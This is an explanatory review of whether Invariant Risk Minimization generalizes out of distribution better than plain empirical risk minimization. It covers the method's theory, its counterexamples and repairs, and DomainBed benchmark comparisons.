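# Do causal invariance methods generalize better out of distribution than plain training?

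## What an invariant predictor is and how Invariant Risk Minimization looks for one

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) is a method for training machine-learning models on data from several sources so that they rely only on patterns that hold in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) because models often predict well on data like their training data but badly once conditions change. The hope is that these shared patterns reflect causes. If the sources are hospitals, for example, a pattern that holds in all of them probably reflects how the disease works, while one that holds in only some may reflect how those hospitals keep records. Researchers still dispute whether models trained with IRM do better in new conditions than models trained in the ordinary way.

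Plain training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the training data and chooses the model with the lowest average error. The theory behind ERM assumes that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is the harder task of predicting well when future data come from a different distribution.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most of camels show desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by classifying green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The link between pasture and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation, one that holds in training but can weaken or reverse elsewhere.

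Now suppose that the photographs come from two countries, and that 80% of the cows stand on grass in the first and 90% in the second. Each country is an environment (a "domain" in benchmarks), meaning one source or condition of data collection with its own distribution. Grass predicts "cow" strongly in both countries, but the strength varies, which suggests that grass is unreliable. ERM ignores this variation because it pools the countries. Arjovsky and colleagues complain that standard practice discards such information even before training begins. For example, the original NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST, a version of that collection, shuffled it so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers.

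In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends the IRM paper, Arjovsky (2019) points out that with unlimited data, ERM would learn to use the animal's shape in the cow example, because shape predicts the label perfectly and grass only 90% of the time. Problems arise when data is limited and models are very large. Lopez-Paz (2026) explains in *Against All Likelihood* that the network can then learn the colour rule for most pictures and memorize the few that contradict it, reaching zero training error while learning little about cows.

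To say what success would mean, Arjovsky and colleagues write R^e(f) for the expected error, or risk, of a predictor f in environment e, and define the OOD risk as the worst case:

R^OOD(f) = the maximum of R^e(f) over all environments e in E_all

Here E_all contains every environment the predictor might meet, including hypothetical ones. The training environments are a small part of it, so this is a severe standard. ERM is, by Arjovsky's own account, essentially the best one can do if the test environments come from the same population of environments as the training ones, only average error matters, and nothing else is known about the data. IRM is useful only if the test environments differ from the training environments more than the training environments differ from one another, or if the user cares about the worst case.

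### The causal idea

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) gives the argument for treating a pattern that holds across environments as causal. The distribution of an outcome Y given all its direct causes stays the same under any intervention on the system that does not act on Y itself. This stability can disappear if one of the causes is left out or an effect of Y is added. The paper's method, Invariant Causal Prediction (ICP), therefore uses stability to look for causes. It tests every subset of the variables to see whether one regression, with one distribution of errors, fits all the environments, and it keeps the variables common to every subset that passes. Peters and colleagues prove that this controls the probability of naming a false cause.

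Searching over subsets of variables does not work for images. The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, and a cow can appear anywhere in the frame, so no fixed set of pixels causes the label. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method to learn the stable features from raw inputs.

### A worked example

Their first example has three variables. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

- X₁ ← noise with variance σ²
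- Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The full set of environments allows any change to the equations for X₁ and X₂, such as setting X₂ to one million, and any σ² within a finite range.

Least squares on both inputs gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). These weights are 1/11 and 10/11 in the first environment and 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. X₂ gets nearly all the weight because it is Y plus a little noise, whereas X₁ differs from Y by much more. If we pool the two environments in equal parts, the average noise variance is 15 and the weights become 1/16 and 15/16. Regression on X₁ alone is the only one of these regressions whose coefficients stay the same, with a weight of 1 in both environments.

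The squared error is (σ² + 225)/256 for the pooled rule and σ² for the invariant rule, Y = X₁. The last column below shows what happens when someone intervenes to hold X₂ at 0.

| Rule | Error at σ² = 10 | Error at σ² = 20 | Error at σ² = 10, X₂ held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares: X₁/16 + 15X₂/16 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 18.8 |
| Invariant rule: X₁ | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The invariant rule's error is eleven times the pooled rule's in the first training environment and twenty-one times in the second. Its advantage appears only after the intervention. If X₂ is held at one million instead of 0, the pooled rule's error rises to almost 10¹², while the invariant rule's stays at 10. Because X₂ can be set arbitrarily high, any linear rule that gives it nonzero weight has infinite OOD risk.

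Three other known methods do not find the invariant rule in this example. Robust optimization minimizes the error in the worst training environment, but Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments. Any such weighting gives X₂ a coefficient between 10/11 and 20/21. Looking for features with the same distribution in every environment would rule out X₁, whose variance doubles from one environment to the other. ICP fails because the noise in Y changes size between environments, so the regression errors do not match.

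### From the definition to a trainable objective

IRM splits a model into a featurizer, Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier, w, which turns the features into a prediction (w is called a classifier even when the prediction is a number). Φ elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments if a single classifier w has the lowest error possible with Φ's features in every environment.

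For the usual error measures, squared error and cross-entropy, the definition is equivalent to requiring that the expected value of Y given the features be the same in every environment, wherever the feature values overlap. For cross-entropy with no restriction on the classifier, Lopez-Paz writes the condition as a conditional independence, meaning that Y does not depend on the environment once the features are given. For example, once a doctor knows the right features of a patient, knowing which hospital the patient is in does not change the prognosis.

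The condition alone is too weak, since a featurizer that outputs nothing but zeros can satisfy it. So IRM asks for the invariant predictor with the lowest training error:

minimize, over Φ and w, the sum of R^e(w∘Φ) over the training environments,
subject to: w minimizes the error on top of Φ in each training environment.

This is an optimization problem on two levels. To check the constraint for one candidate featurizer, a computer has to solve a separate training problem in every environment, and then do it all again for the next candidate. For neural networks that is impractical, and Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a version they call IRMv1:

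minimize, over Φ, the sum over training environments of R^e(Φ) + λ · (dR^e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²

Now Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The derivative measures how the error in environment e changes as all the predictions are scaled by a common factor. If no rescaling reduces the error, the penalty in that environment is zero. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and λ = 0 reduces the objective to ERM.

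One fixed number can stand in for a whole classifier partly because the split between featurizer and classifier is arbitrary. An invertible transformation can be moved from one to the other without changing the predictions, so we can fix the classifier and learn only the featurizer. The other reason is a theorem about linear models. Let v be the vector of weights that a linear predictor puts on the inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that v can be written as a featurizer followed by a classifier that is optimal in every environment exactly when the gradient of each environment's error at v is perpendicular to v. This is equivalent to each error having zero derivative when v is rescaled. If the condition holds, we can build a featurizer that keeps the direction v and discards every direction in which some environment's error could still fall, so no classifier on top of it can improve on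 v in any environment.

A more obvious penalty, the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment, proved unusable when Arjovsky and colleagues tried it on the example. As the featurizer shrinks X₂ towards zero, the best classifier needs an ever larger weight to compensate, so the penalty jumps at the point the optimizer should reach.

The gradient penalty works better, as the example shows. For the pooled rule, the derivative is 30(15 − σ²)/256. This is +0.59 in the first environment, where predictions are about 1.5% too large, and −0.59 in the second, where they are slightly too small. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM settles on this rule. IRMv1 squares each derivative before adding, so both increase the penalty. For the rule Y = X₁, the derivative is zero in both environments because the noise in Y is unrelated to X₁.

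Nor can any other useful linear rule escape. For weights a on X₁ and b on X₂, the derivative is twice

σ² · [(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b²

and for this to vanish at two different values of σ², the bracket and b² must both be zero. So b = 0, and a is 0 or 1. The choice a = 0 predicts zero always, with errors of 20 and 40, and the error term rejects it in favour of the invariant rule.

The invariant rule has a lower penalized error than the pooled rule only if λ exceeds about 41, because the pooled rule's penalties sum to just 0.69, while its total error is 1.9 against the invariant rule's 30. The sample code that Arjovsky and colleagues give for a variant of this example multiplies the error term by 0.00001, which is equivalent to setting λ to 100,000. Fresh data from the training environments would not help in choosing such a value, since the pooled rule always has the lower error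 on those data.

### What the theory guarantees

A guarantee for new environments needs two steps. Arjovsky's thesis gives the easy one. If a featurizer is nearly invariant across all environments, and a predictor built on it has low training error at every value of the features, then the predictor's error in any new environment is at most its training error plus a constant times the departure from invariance. The hard step is showing that invariance in the training environments, the only ones where it can be checked, extends to all environments.

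The IRM paper's main result, Theorem 9, gives conditions under which a linear featurizer that elicits an invariant predictor in the training environments does so in every environment. Y must be a linear function of some hidden variables plus independent noise. The observed inputs must be a linear mixture of those variables and others, which may correlate with the noise in any way, and the variables that determine Y must be recoverable from the inputs. The data need not be Gaussian or come from a causal graph. The training environments must also be numerous and diverse enough, where "diverse" means roughly that no environment's statistics are redundant given the others'. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that exceptions to this diversity condition are vanishingly rare.

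The theorem requires numerous environments: more than d − r + d/r for d inputs and a featurizer that preserves r independent directions. For 100 inputs, that means more than 199 environments if r is 1 and more than 52 if r is 50. Few real datasets have 50 environments, let alone 200. That number is sufficient but not always necessary. In the three-variable example, the formula gives four environments, but the algebra above needed only two. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic for this reason, though a later proof showed that IRM can fail with too few environments, even in linear problems.

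The paper proves no such guarantee for nonlinear models, including neural networks. Its authors expected that each new environment would again rule out some wrong predictors, but they could not define the kind of diversity the environments need and show that it usually holds. The thesis goes a little further, with a theorem that requires more environments than the number of adjustable parameters divided by the number of features. A network with a million parameters and a hundred features would need over 10,000 environments. The theorem also assumes that the environments are diverse enough, and Arjovsky calls it "mostly illustrative".

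A second gap is that, in a nonlinear model, a zero IRMv1 penalty means only that rescaling the output would not reduce the error. The true relation between output and label could still differ between environments in ways that a single multiplier does not detect. Arjovsky and colleagues leave open whether such predictors can have both a low penalty and a low error term.

The thesis also has a more encouraging result. Suppose that a hidden cause determines a yes-or-no label up to some noise, that a hidden effect agrees with the label at a rate that differs between environments, and that the input is an invertible mixture of the cause and the effect. Then, for almost any two agreement rates, two environments are enough to ensure that every featurizer that elicits an invariant predictor discards the effect. However, the proof requires the label's probabilities given the features to match exactly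 across environments, which is a stronger condition than the IRMv1 penalty enforces.

### The first experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, they enlarged the three-variable example by giving X₁ and X₂ ten dimensions each, and in some versions they added a hidden common cause or scrambled the inputs. They trained on 1,000 samples from three environments. IRM estimated the causal weights more accurately than ERM or ICP in all eight versions, and in most its error was orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. By the formula of Theorem 9, a featurizer that keeps ten of the twenty directions would need more than twelve environments, so IRM again did well with fewer than the theory requires.

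The second experiment, Colored MNIST, fits the two-environment result just described and became the standard demonstration of IRM. It uses MNIST's images of handwritten digits, labelled 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. A random 25% of the labels are then flipped, so predictions based on the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Each image is coloured red or green according to its final label, with exceptions for 20% of images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label with 80% and 90% accuracy in training, better than shape does, but with 10% accuracy in the test.

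They trained small neural networks ten times with each method. The mean accuracies were:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM relied on colour and did far worse in the test than random guessing. IRM's training accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was almost 50 points higher. That was within about six points of a network given no colour information, though IRM's test accuracy varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. IRM was not fully invariant, because the relation between output and label still differed between environments for the most extreme outputs. The paper attributes this to the small number of examples there.

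The experiment shows that IRMv1 can work in a nonlinear problem with two environments, but not how often it does. The score on this task depends heavily on how the hyperparameters, including λ, are selected. The shift is also extreme, since the colour correlation reverses in the test environment rather than just weakening. The 25% label noise is essential to the design because without it shape would predict the label perfectly, as it does for cows, and ERM would reach the right answer given enough data. With the noise, more data only reinforces ERM's reliance on colour.

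The IRM paper closes with a dialogue between two invented graduate students, Eric and Irma. Eric argues that in most supervised learning, including image classification, people produce the labels by looking at the inputs. If annotators everywhere judge pictures in the same way, the probability of a label given the picture is the same in every environment, and the whole picture is an invariant feature. Irma agrees that ERM then has "great chances of succeeding". She expects invariance to help when the label is not produced from the input, as when the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result.

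According to Arjovsky's thesis, ERM finds the right answer with human annotation of this kind if the environments cover the same range of inputs, the data are unlimited and the model is flexible enough. Real datasets are finite, so a network can still rely on pasture, and Arjovsky thinks invariance could help there too, once someone improves the method. But the thesis also describes human annotation as the common way to label supervised datasets, so many ordinary image-recognition tasks are ones where IRM's inventors expected plain training to be hard to beat.

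## When the IRM objective finds invariant features and when it does not

Theorem 9 gives a number of environments that is enough for IRM to work in linear problems, but it does not show what happens with fewer. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) answered that question for a simple classification model in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, and their result is the main theoretical case against IRM.

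In their model the label y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. Two groups of hidden features depend on it:

- Invariant features z_c have a normal distribution with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c², the same in every environment.
- Environmental features z_e have a normal distribution with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², and both of these change from one environment to another.

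There are d_c invariant features (z_c), d_e environmental features (z_e) and E training environments. The learner sees some transformation of all the features that loses no information. It has unlimited data from each environment, so any failure is due to the objective rather than too few examples. The target is the optimal invariant predictor, which makes the best use of z_c and ignores z_e.

### Counting environments in the linear case

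Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when the transformation and the featurizer are both linear, the optimal invariant predictor is the optimum of the IRM objective if and only if the number of training environments, E, is greater than the dimension of the environmental features, d_e. With d_e environments or fewer, some featurizer that uses environmental features also satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training error, so even an exact solution to the IRM problem is not the optimal invariant predictor.

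The construction uses the fact that if a feature is normally distributed around +m for one label and −m for the other, its best coefficient is 2m divided by its variance. So a feature can change a great deal between environments and keep the same best coefficient, as long as m and the variance grow in proportion.

This example has two training environments, two equally common labels, and two environmental features. We project the environmental features onto the direction (1, 1)/√2 to get a single number, and compare it with one invariant feature that has mean 0.5 and variance 1.

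| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of z_e when y = +1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (−1, −1) |
| Variance of z_e | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean of the projected feature | 0.71 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Best coefficient for it | 1.41 | 1.41 | −2.83 |
| Accuracy, invariant feature only | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Accuracy, projected feature only | 76% | 84% | 8% |
| Accuracy, both features | 81% | 87% | 19% |

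The best coefficient is 1.41 in both training environments, so the projected feature counts as invariant under IRM. The predictor that uses both features has a lower training error than the one that uses only the invariant feature, so IRM selects the predictor that uses both. In the new environment, that predictor is wrong four times out of five.

The projected feature alone also has a lower error than the invariant one. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this can happen generally. With d_e environments or fewer, a predictor that uses only environmental features can satisfy IRM's constraint and still have a lower error than the optimal invariant predictor. This mainly requires the projected feature to separate the labels better than the invariant features do. In their simulations, with the two kinds of feature about equally strong, this remained possible until the number of environments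 approached d_e − d_c.

A third environment with mean (1, 1) and variance 1 can reveal the false feature, because the best coefficient there is 2.83, not 1.41. Each new environment adds an equation that a false feature must satisfy, and a projection of d_e features has only about d_e adjustable weights.

The stated threshold is slightly too low. With exactly d_e + 1 environments, the means satisfy only one linear relation, so one of the proof's conditions never holds, and IRM can still fail. For example, an environmental feature could have mean 1 and variance 1 in one environment and mean 2 and variance 4 in another, while an invariant feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in both. The mixture 2.37·z_c + 0.67·z_e then has a best coefficient of about 1 in both environments. It predicts the label correctly 89% and 91% of the time, compared with 84% for the invariant feature. Such exceptions are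 rare only with d_e + 2 environments or more, although Rosenfeld and colleagues treat the degenerate sets of environments that their proof excludes as vanishingly rare in general.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested the threshold by training IRM on simulated data with three invariant and six environmental features. With up to six environments, IRM performed about the same as ERM, which failed badly once the environmental correlations reversed. With more than six, IRM came close to the optimal invariant predictor. But training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

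A photograph probably has far more environmental features than the handful of environments in a typical dataset, though nobody knows how many. Colored MNIST has one environmental feature, colour, and two training environments. How the environments differ also matters. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows in a similar model that no amount of data can identify the invariant features if the mean of the spurious features is the same in every training environment.

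### A predictor that only looks invariant

With a nonlinear featurizer, counting environments no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that does almost perfectly on the IRM objective and fails in new environments:

1. In the space of environmental features, draw a ball around each training mean μ_e and another around −μ_e, large enough to hold nearly all the examples from that environment.
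2. Inside the balls, output only the invariant features. The predictor then matches the optimal invariant predictor.
3. Outside the balls, output all the features and use ERM's weights. The predictor then matches ERM.

In high dimensions, a ball centered at the mean contains almost all the examples even if its radius is only slightly larger than their typical distance from the mean. If the variance is 1 and the radius is √(2d_e), where d_e is the number of environmental features, at most a fraction exp(−d_e/8) of the training examples falls outside. For 100 features, that is about four in a million. The gradient penalty shrinks with the square of this fraction, so it is exponentially small in d_e.

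In a new environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means, almost every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. The required distance grows with √d_e, which Rosenfeld and colleagues argue is only moderately more than the usual distance between environments. If ERM's weights also work reasonably well in every training environment, and the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough in the new one, the predictor's error there is above 97.5% minus a small correction.

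This proves that a nearly perfect score on the IRM objective guarantees nothing about distant environments, but it does not prove that training will find a predictor that scores well and fails there. The featurizer would have to change its behaviour at the surface of a set of balls in a hidden space, where it has almost no data to learn from. A realistic sample may contain no examples outside the balls, and what a network does there depends on its architecture, initialization and training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the featurizer memorize them.

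Rosenfeld and colleagues give an existence proof, which is too weak to support their conclusion that IRM fundamentally does not improve on ERM in this setting. Several related methods also fail under the same construction, including risk extrapolation (REx), which penalizes differences in error between environments.

### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a predictor could have a low IRMv1 penalty and a low training error without being invariant. Kamath and colleagues found such a predictor in a problem with only two bits of input.

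The problem is a simplified version of Colored MNIST with two input bits, X₁ and X₂, and a label Y that is +1 or −1. X₁ stands for the digit's shape and disagrees with Y 10% of the time in every environment. X₂ stands for colour and disagrees with Y 20% of the time in the first training environment, 25% in the second and 90% in the test environment. Unlike in the original Colored MNIST, shape predicts the label better than colour even in training.

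Let u be the prediction when both bits are +1, and v the prediction when shape is +1 and colour is −1. By symmetry the other two predictions are −u and −v. For squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment with colour error rate β if

(0.9 − 0.8β)u² + (0.1 + 0.8β)v² = (0.9 − β)u + (β − 0.1)v

Both sides are linear in β, so an equation that holds for two environments holds for all of them. Matching the terms in β gives either u = v or u + v = 1.25. If u = v, the solutions are the useless predictor u = v = 0 and the invariant predictor u = v = 0.8. If u + v = 1.25, the solutions are u = 0.96 and v = 0.29, or the reverse, and these predictors depend on colour.

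The next table shows half the mean squared error, with "IRMv1" meaning its solution as λ goes to infinity.

| Predictor | u | v | Training, β = 0.20 | Training, β = 0.25 | Test, β = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

(Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM's test error, but the predictor's values give 0.30.)

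IRMv1 selects the third predictor because it has a lower training error than the invariant one. This predictor relies on colour even more than ERM does and performs worse in the test. In both training environments it is too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These two mistakes cancel in the single average that IRMv1 checks. The full IRM constraint applies to each output value separately, so it rejects the predictor. More environments do not help IRMv1 unless they raise the average colour error rate above about 0.29.

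Only the predictors' confidence suffers here. Their yes-or-no answers all follow shape, so all three are right 90% of the time in the test. Kamath and colleagues then trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with the same error rates, 100 times with random hyperparameters. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test error, whereas IRMv1 easily beat ERM on the original Colored MNIST.

Limited data can also cause IRM to fail. Correlations in a finite sample differ slightly from their true values, so an exact constraint may leave only the useless predictor. Kamath and colleagues show this with three environments in which shape disagrees with the label exactly 25% of the time. If those rates change to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and the colour rates change by similarly small amounts, IRMv1 with infinite λ predicts zero for every input. IRMv1 can tolerate such noise with a finite λ, but they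 know of no principled way to choose its value.

Even the full version of IRM can choose badly if there is more than one invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two, where the predictor with the lower error in every training environment has the higher worst-case error. It may well be normal to have several invariant predictors. According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), any set of variables that contains all the direct causes of Y and none of its effects is invariant, so the direct causes are only the smallest such set.

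### Where theory favours IRM

The strongest theoretical argument for IRM depends on how the spurious correlation arises. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares IRM with plain training in two kinds of problem.

Covariate shift, where only the input distribution changes, is the human-annotation case that Eric raised in the IRM paper's dialogue. Arjovsky's thesis gives conditions under which ERM succeeds in this case. Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM converges to the same predictor as ERM under very similar conditions. IRM also needs nearly the same amount of data, so it offers no advantage over ERM.

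In the other kind of problem, a feature correlates with the label because the label causes it (anticausal data) or because something hidden affects both (confounded data). ERM then keeps using that feature even with unlimited data. Ahuja and colleagues prove that a version of IRMv1, with the penalty held below a small tolerance ε, gets within about √ε of the right predictor, using an amount of data proportional to 1/ε². They assume that:

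- the data follow the linear model of Theorem 9, or a version in which the label is a polynomial function of its hidden causes
- the class of models contains the right predictor
- the training environments are diverse enough, and their number grows like nᵖ for n inputs and a polynomial of degree p

The last assumption is the hardest to meet, since nᵖ is 10,000 with 100 inputs and a quadratic relation. This result is therefore consistent with that of Rosenfeld and colleagues. In both, IRM has an advantage only when there are many environments.

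Ahuja and colleagues also built new versions of Colored MNIST, each with two training environments. In the covariate-shift version, where the colour correlation came from selecting which images to include, IRM and ERM did about equally well. IRM did much better on the original, anticausal version and on a mixed one. On the confounded version, IRM's test error was 45% and ERM's was 70%, but random guessing gives 50%.

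Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, drop the assumption of linear or polynomial relations. They divide the input into a part X₁, whose relation to the label never changes, and a part X₂ that may behave in any way at all. For squared error, they prove that a solution of the full IRM problem has the lowest possible OOD risk under four conditions:

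- every featurizer that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments
- the training environments together cover all values of X₁
- the featurizer's output has at least as many dimensions as X₁
- the distribution of the label given X₁ has a continuous density

A similar theorem covers classification. The first condition assumes the step that is hard to prove in any guarantee for IRM, and Toyota and Fukumizu do not establish when it holds in their setting. They also assume that the full IRM problem can be solved exactly, so their results do not cover IRMv1.

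The second assumption is also serious. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that, with only two environments, deciding whether any non-trivial linear invariant predictor exists is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this efficiently in every case, though particular cases may still be easy.

### Repaired versions

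Many researchers have tried to fix IRMv1. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove that if the total training error is at most δ, the penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how quickly the gradient can change. This matters for large networks, because a network that fits its training data almost perfectly has almost no penalty, whichever features it uses.

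The proposed remedy is to square the gradient for each example before averaging, so that errors in opposite directions can no longer cancel. One variant, v-IRMv1, also penalizes differences in this average between environments. Another, mm-IRMv1, gives extra weight to the environment where the average is largest, to imitate conditions more extreme than any in training. If the labels are noisy, however, the new penalty is not zero even for the invariant predictor.

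Yoshida and Slavakis ran their own tests on two coloured datasets and two sets of ordinary images, PACS and VLCS. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS contains photographs from four collections. Their figures are mean test accuracies over three runs.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
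| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| v-IRMv1 | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |
| mm-IRMv1 | 66.8% | 73.5% | 72.7% | 59.0% |

The repair adds 3.4 points to IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, but Yoshida and Slavakis selected models on the coloured datasets using data from the test environment, which a real user would not have. On PACS and VLCS they selected models using only training environments, and v-IRMv1 is 0.8 points behind ERM on one dataset and 0.7 ahead on the other, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 2.1 points. They searched for good settings of their new penalties but describe no such search for ERM, so these results do not show how the repair compares with well-tuned plain training.

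*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) introduces A-IRM, which learns which training environments to use instead of changing the IRM penalty. In the paper's own tests, A-IRM reaches 72.3% accuracy on Colored MNIST, against 66.8% for IRM. That is close to the 73.0% that Arjovsky and colleagues got with greyscale images. But a gain on a dataset with one known spurious feature is only weak evidence that the method would help on ordinary photographs.

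## How IRM and plain training compare on shared benchmarks

In the experiments described so far, researchers who proposed, criticized or modified IRM chose the datasets and settings for their own purposes. Two of IRM's four inventors later built DomainBed, a benchmark that applies the same procedure to every method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used it to compare ERM with eight specialized methods, including IRM. None of the eight beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point.

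The July 2020 version of DomainBed has seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are synthetic. PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet contain images of objects in different styles or from different collections, and Terra Incognita contains photos of wild animals taken by automatic cameras in different places. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment for testing, trained on the rest, and repeated this for every environment. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and each held-out environment. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, so the margins of error include variation from the hyperparameter search. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

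### Three rules for choosing a model

After 20 attempts, someone has to decide which model to use. Normally we would pick the one that does best on fresh data resembling the test data, but here the test environment is supposed to be unknown. DomainBed reports results under three rules:

- **Training-environment validation** sets aside a fifth of the data from each training environment and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled remainder. It assumes that the test data will resemble the training data.
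- **Leave-one-environment-out** trains each setting several times, omitting a different training environment each time. It picks the setting with the best average accuracy on the omitted environments and retrains with all of them. It assumes that training and test environments come from the same population of environments.
- **Oracle selection** picks the model that does best on labelled data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark, since a real user has no such data. They include it for methods that lack a selection rule of their own, and they allow it to consider only the final state of each of the 20 networks.

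"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that a method without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete. Lacking such a rule is a serious problem for IRM, because its results depend on the penalty weight λ.

The table gives the accuracies from the July 2020 version, in percent.

| Dataset | ERM, training validation | IRM, training validation | ERM, leave-one-out | IRM, leave-one-out | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
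|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.1 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 82.9 | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 66.6 | 67.3 | 66.7 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 47.9 | 46.2 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 35.7 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
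| Average | 67.0 | 66.0 | 63.8 | 62.9 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

The average gap between IRM and plain training depends heavily on two datasets. With training-environment validation, DomainNet accounts for 5.5 of the 6.6 points that IRM loses, summed over all seven datasets. On the other six, IRM is only 0.2 points behind on average. With oracle selection, IRM's small lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, and without that dataset it would be 1.8 points behind.

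### Why IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST disappears

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM only on the environment where the colour correlation reverses, while DomainBed holds out each of the three environments in turn. The columns below show the share of test images whose colour contradicts the label. The figures are again from July 2020.

| Selection rule | Method | 10% | 20% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
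| Training validation | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 |
| | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 |
| Leave-one-out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 |
| | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 |
| Oracle | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 |
| | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Two of the three columns are of little use for comparing the methods, because IRM has something to gain only when the 90% environment is held out. When the 10% environment is held out, the methods train on the 20% and 90% environments. Colour agrees with the label in 45% of those pooled images, so it is almost useless for prediction, and ERM learns the digit's shape. When the 20% environment is held out, colour agrees with the label in exactly half of the pooled training images.

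In that case, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in the training environments and in the validation images, which come from the same environments. A model that uses shape can be right at most 75% of the time, so training-environment validation favours models that use colour, whether they come from IRM or plain training. Both methods score 10% on the test environment, the same as a model that uses only colour.

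Leave-one-environment-out selection does not help, because colour also predicts the label in whichever training environment it omits. In the other two columns it is harmful, because a network trained on one environment learns a colour rule that fails in the other, and so scores worse than a network that has learned nothing. This is probably why the selected models score close to 50%.

With oracle selection, IRM scores 65.2% and ERM 30.0%. So some of IRM's 20 settings produced a model that mostly ignores colour, but identifying them required labelled data from the test environment. This supports IRM more as a training objective than as a method usable without knowing the test environment.

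### The later version and its limits

For the ICLR version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) expanded the comparison to fourteen algorithms and 58,000 models. ERM has higher average accuracy than IRM under all three selection methods: 66.6% to 65.4% with training-environment validation, 63.2% to 62.0% with leave-one-environment-out, and 68.7% to 66.9% with oracle selection. Under oracle selection, IRM still leads on Colored MNIST, by 67.7% to 57.8%, but it scores only 28.0% on DomainNet, against ERM's 41.3%.

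IRM's 28.0% on DomainNet with oracle selection is lower than the 33.9% it gets with training-environment validation. Oracle selection does not allow early stopping, so IRM's networks may have got worse late in training. The result also varied a lot between the three repetitions, with a standard error of 5.1 points.

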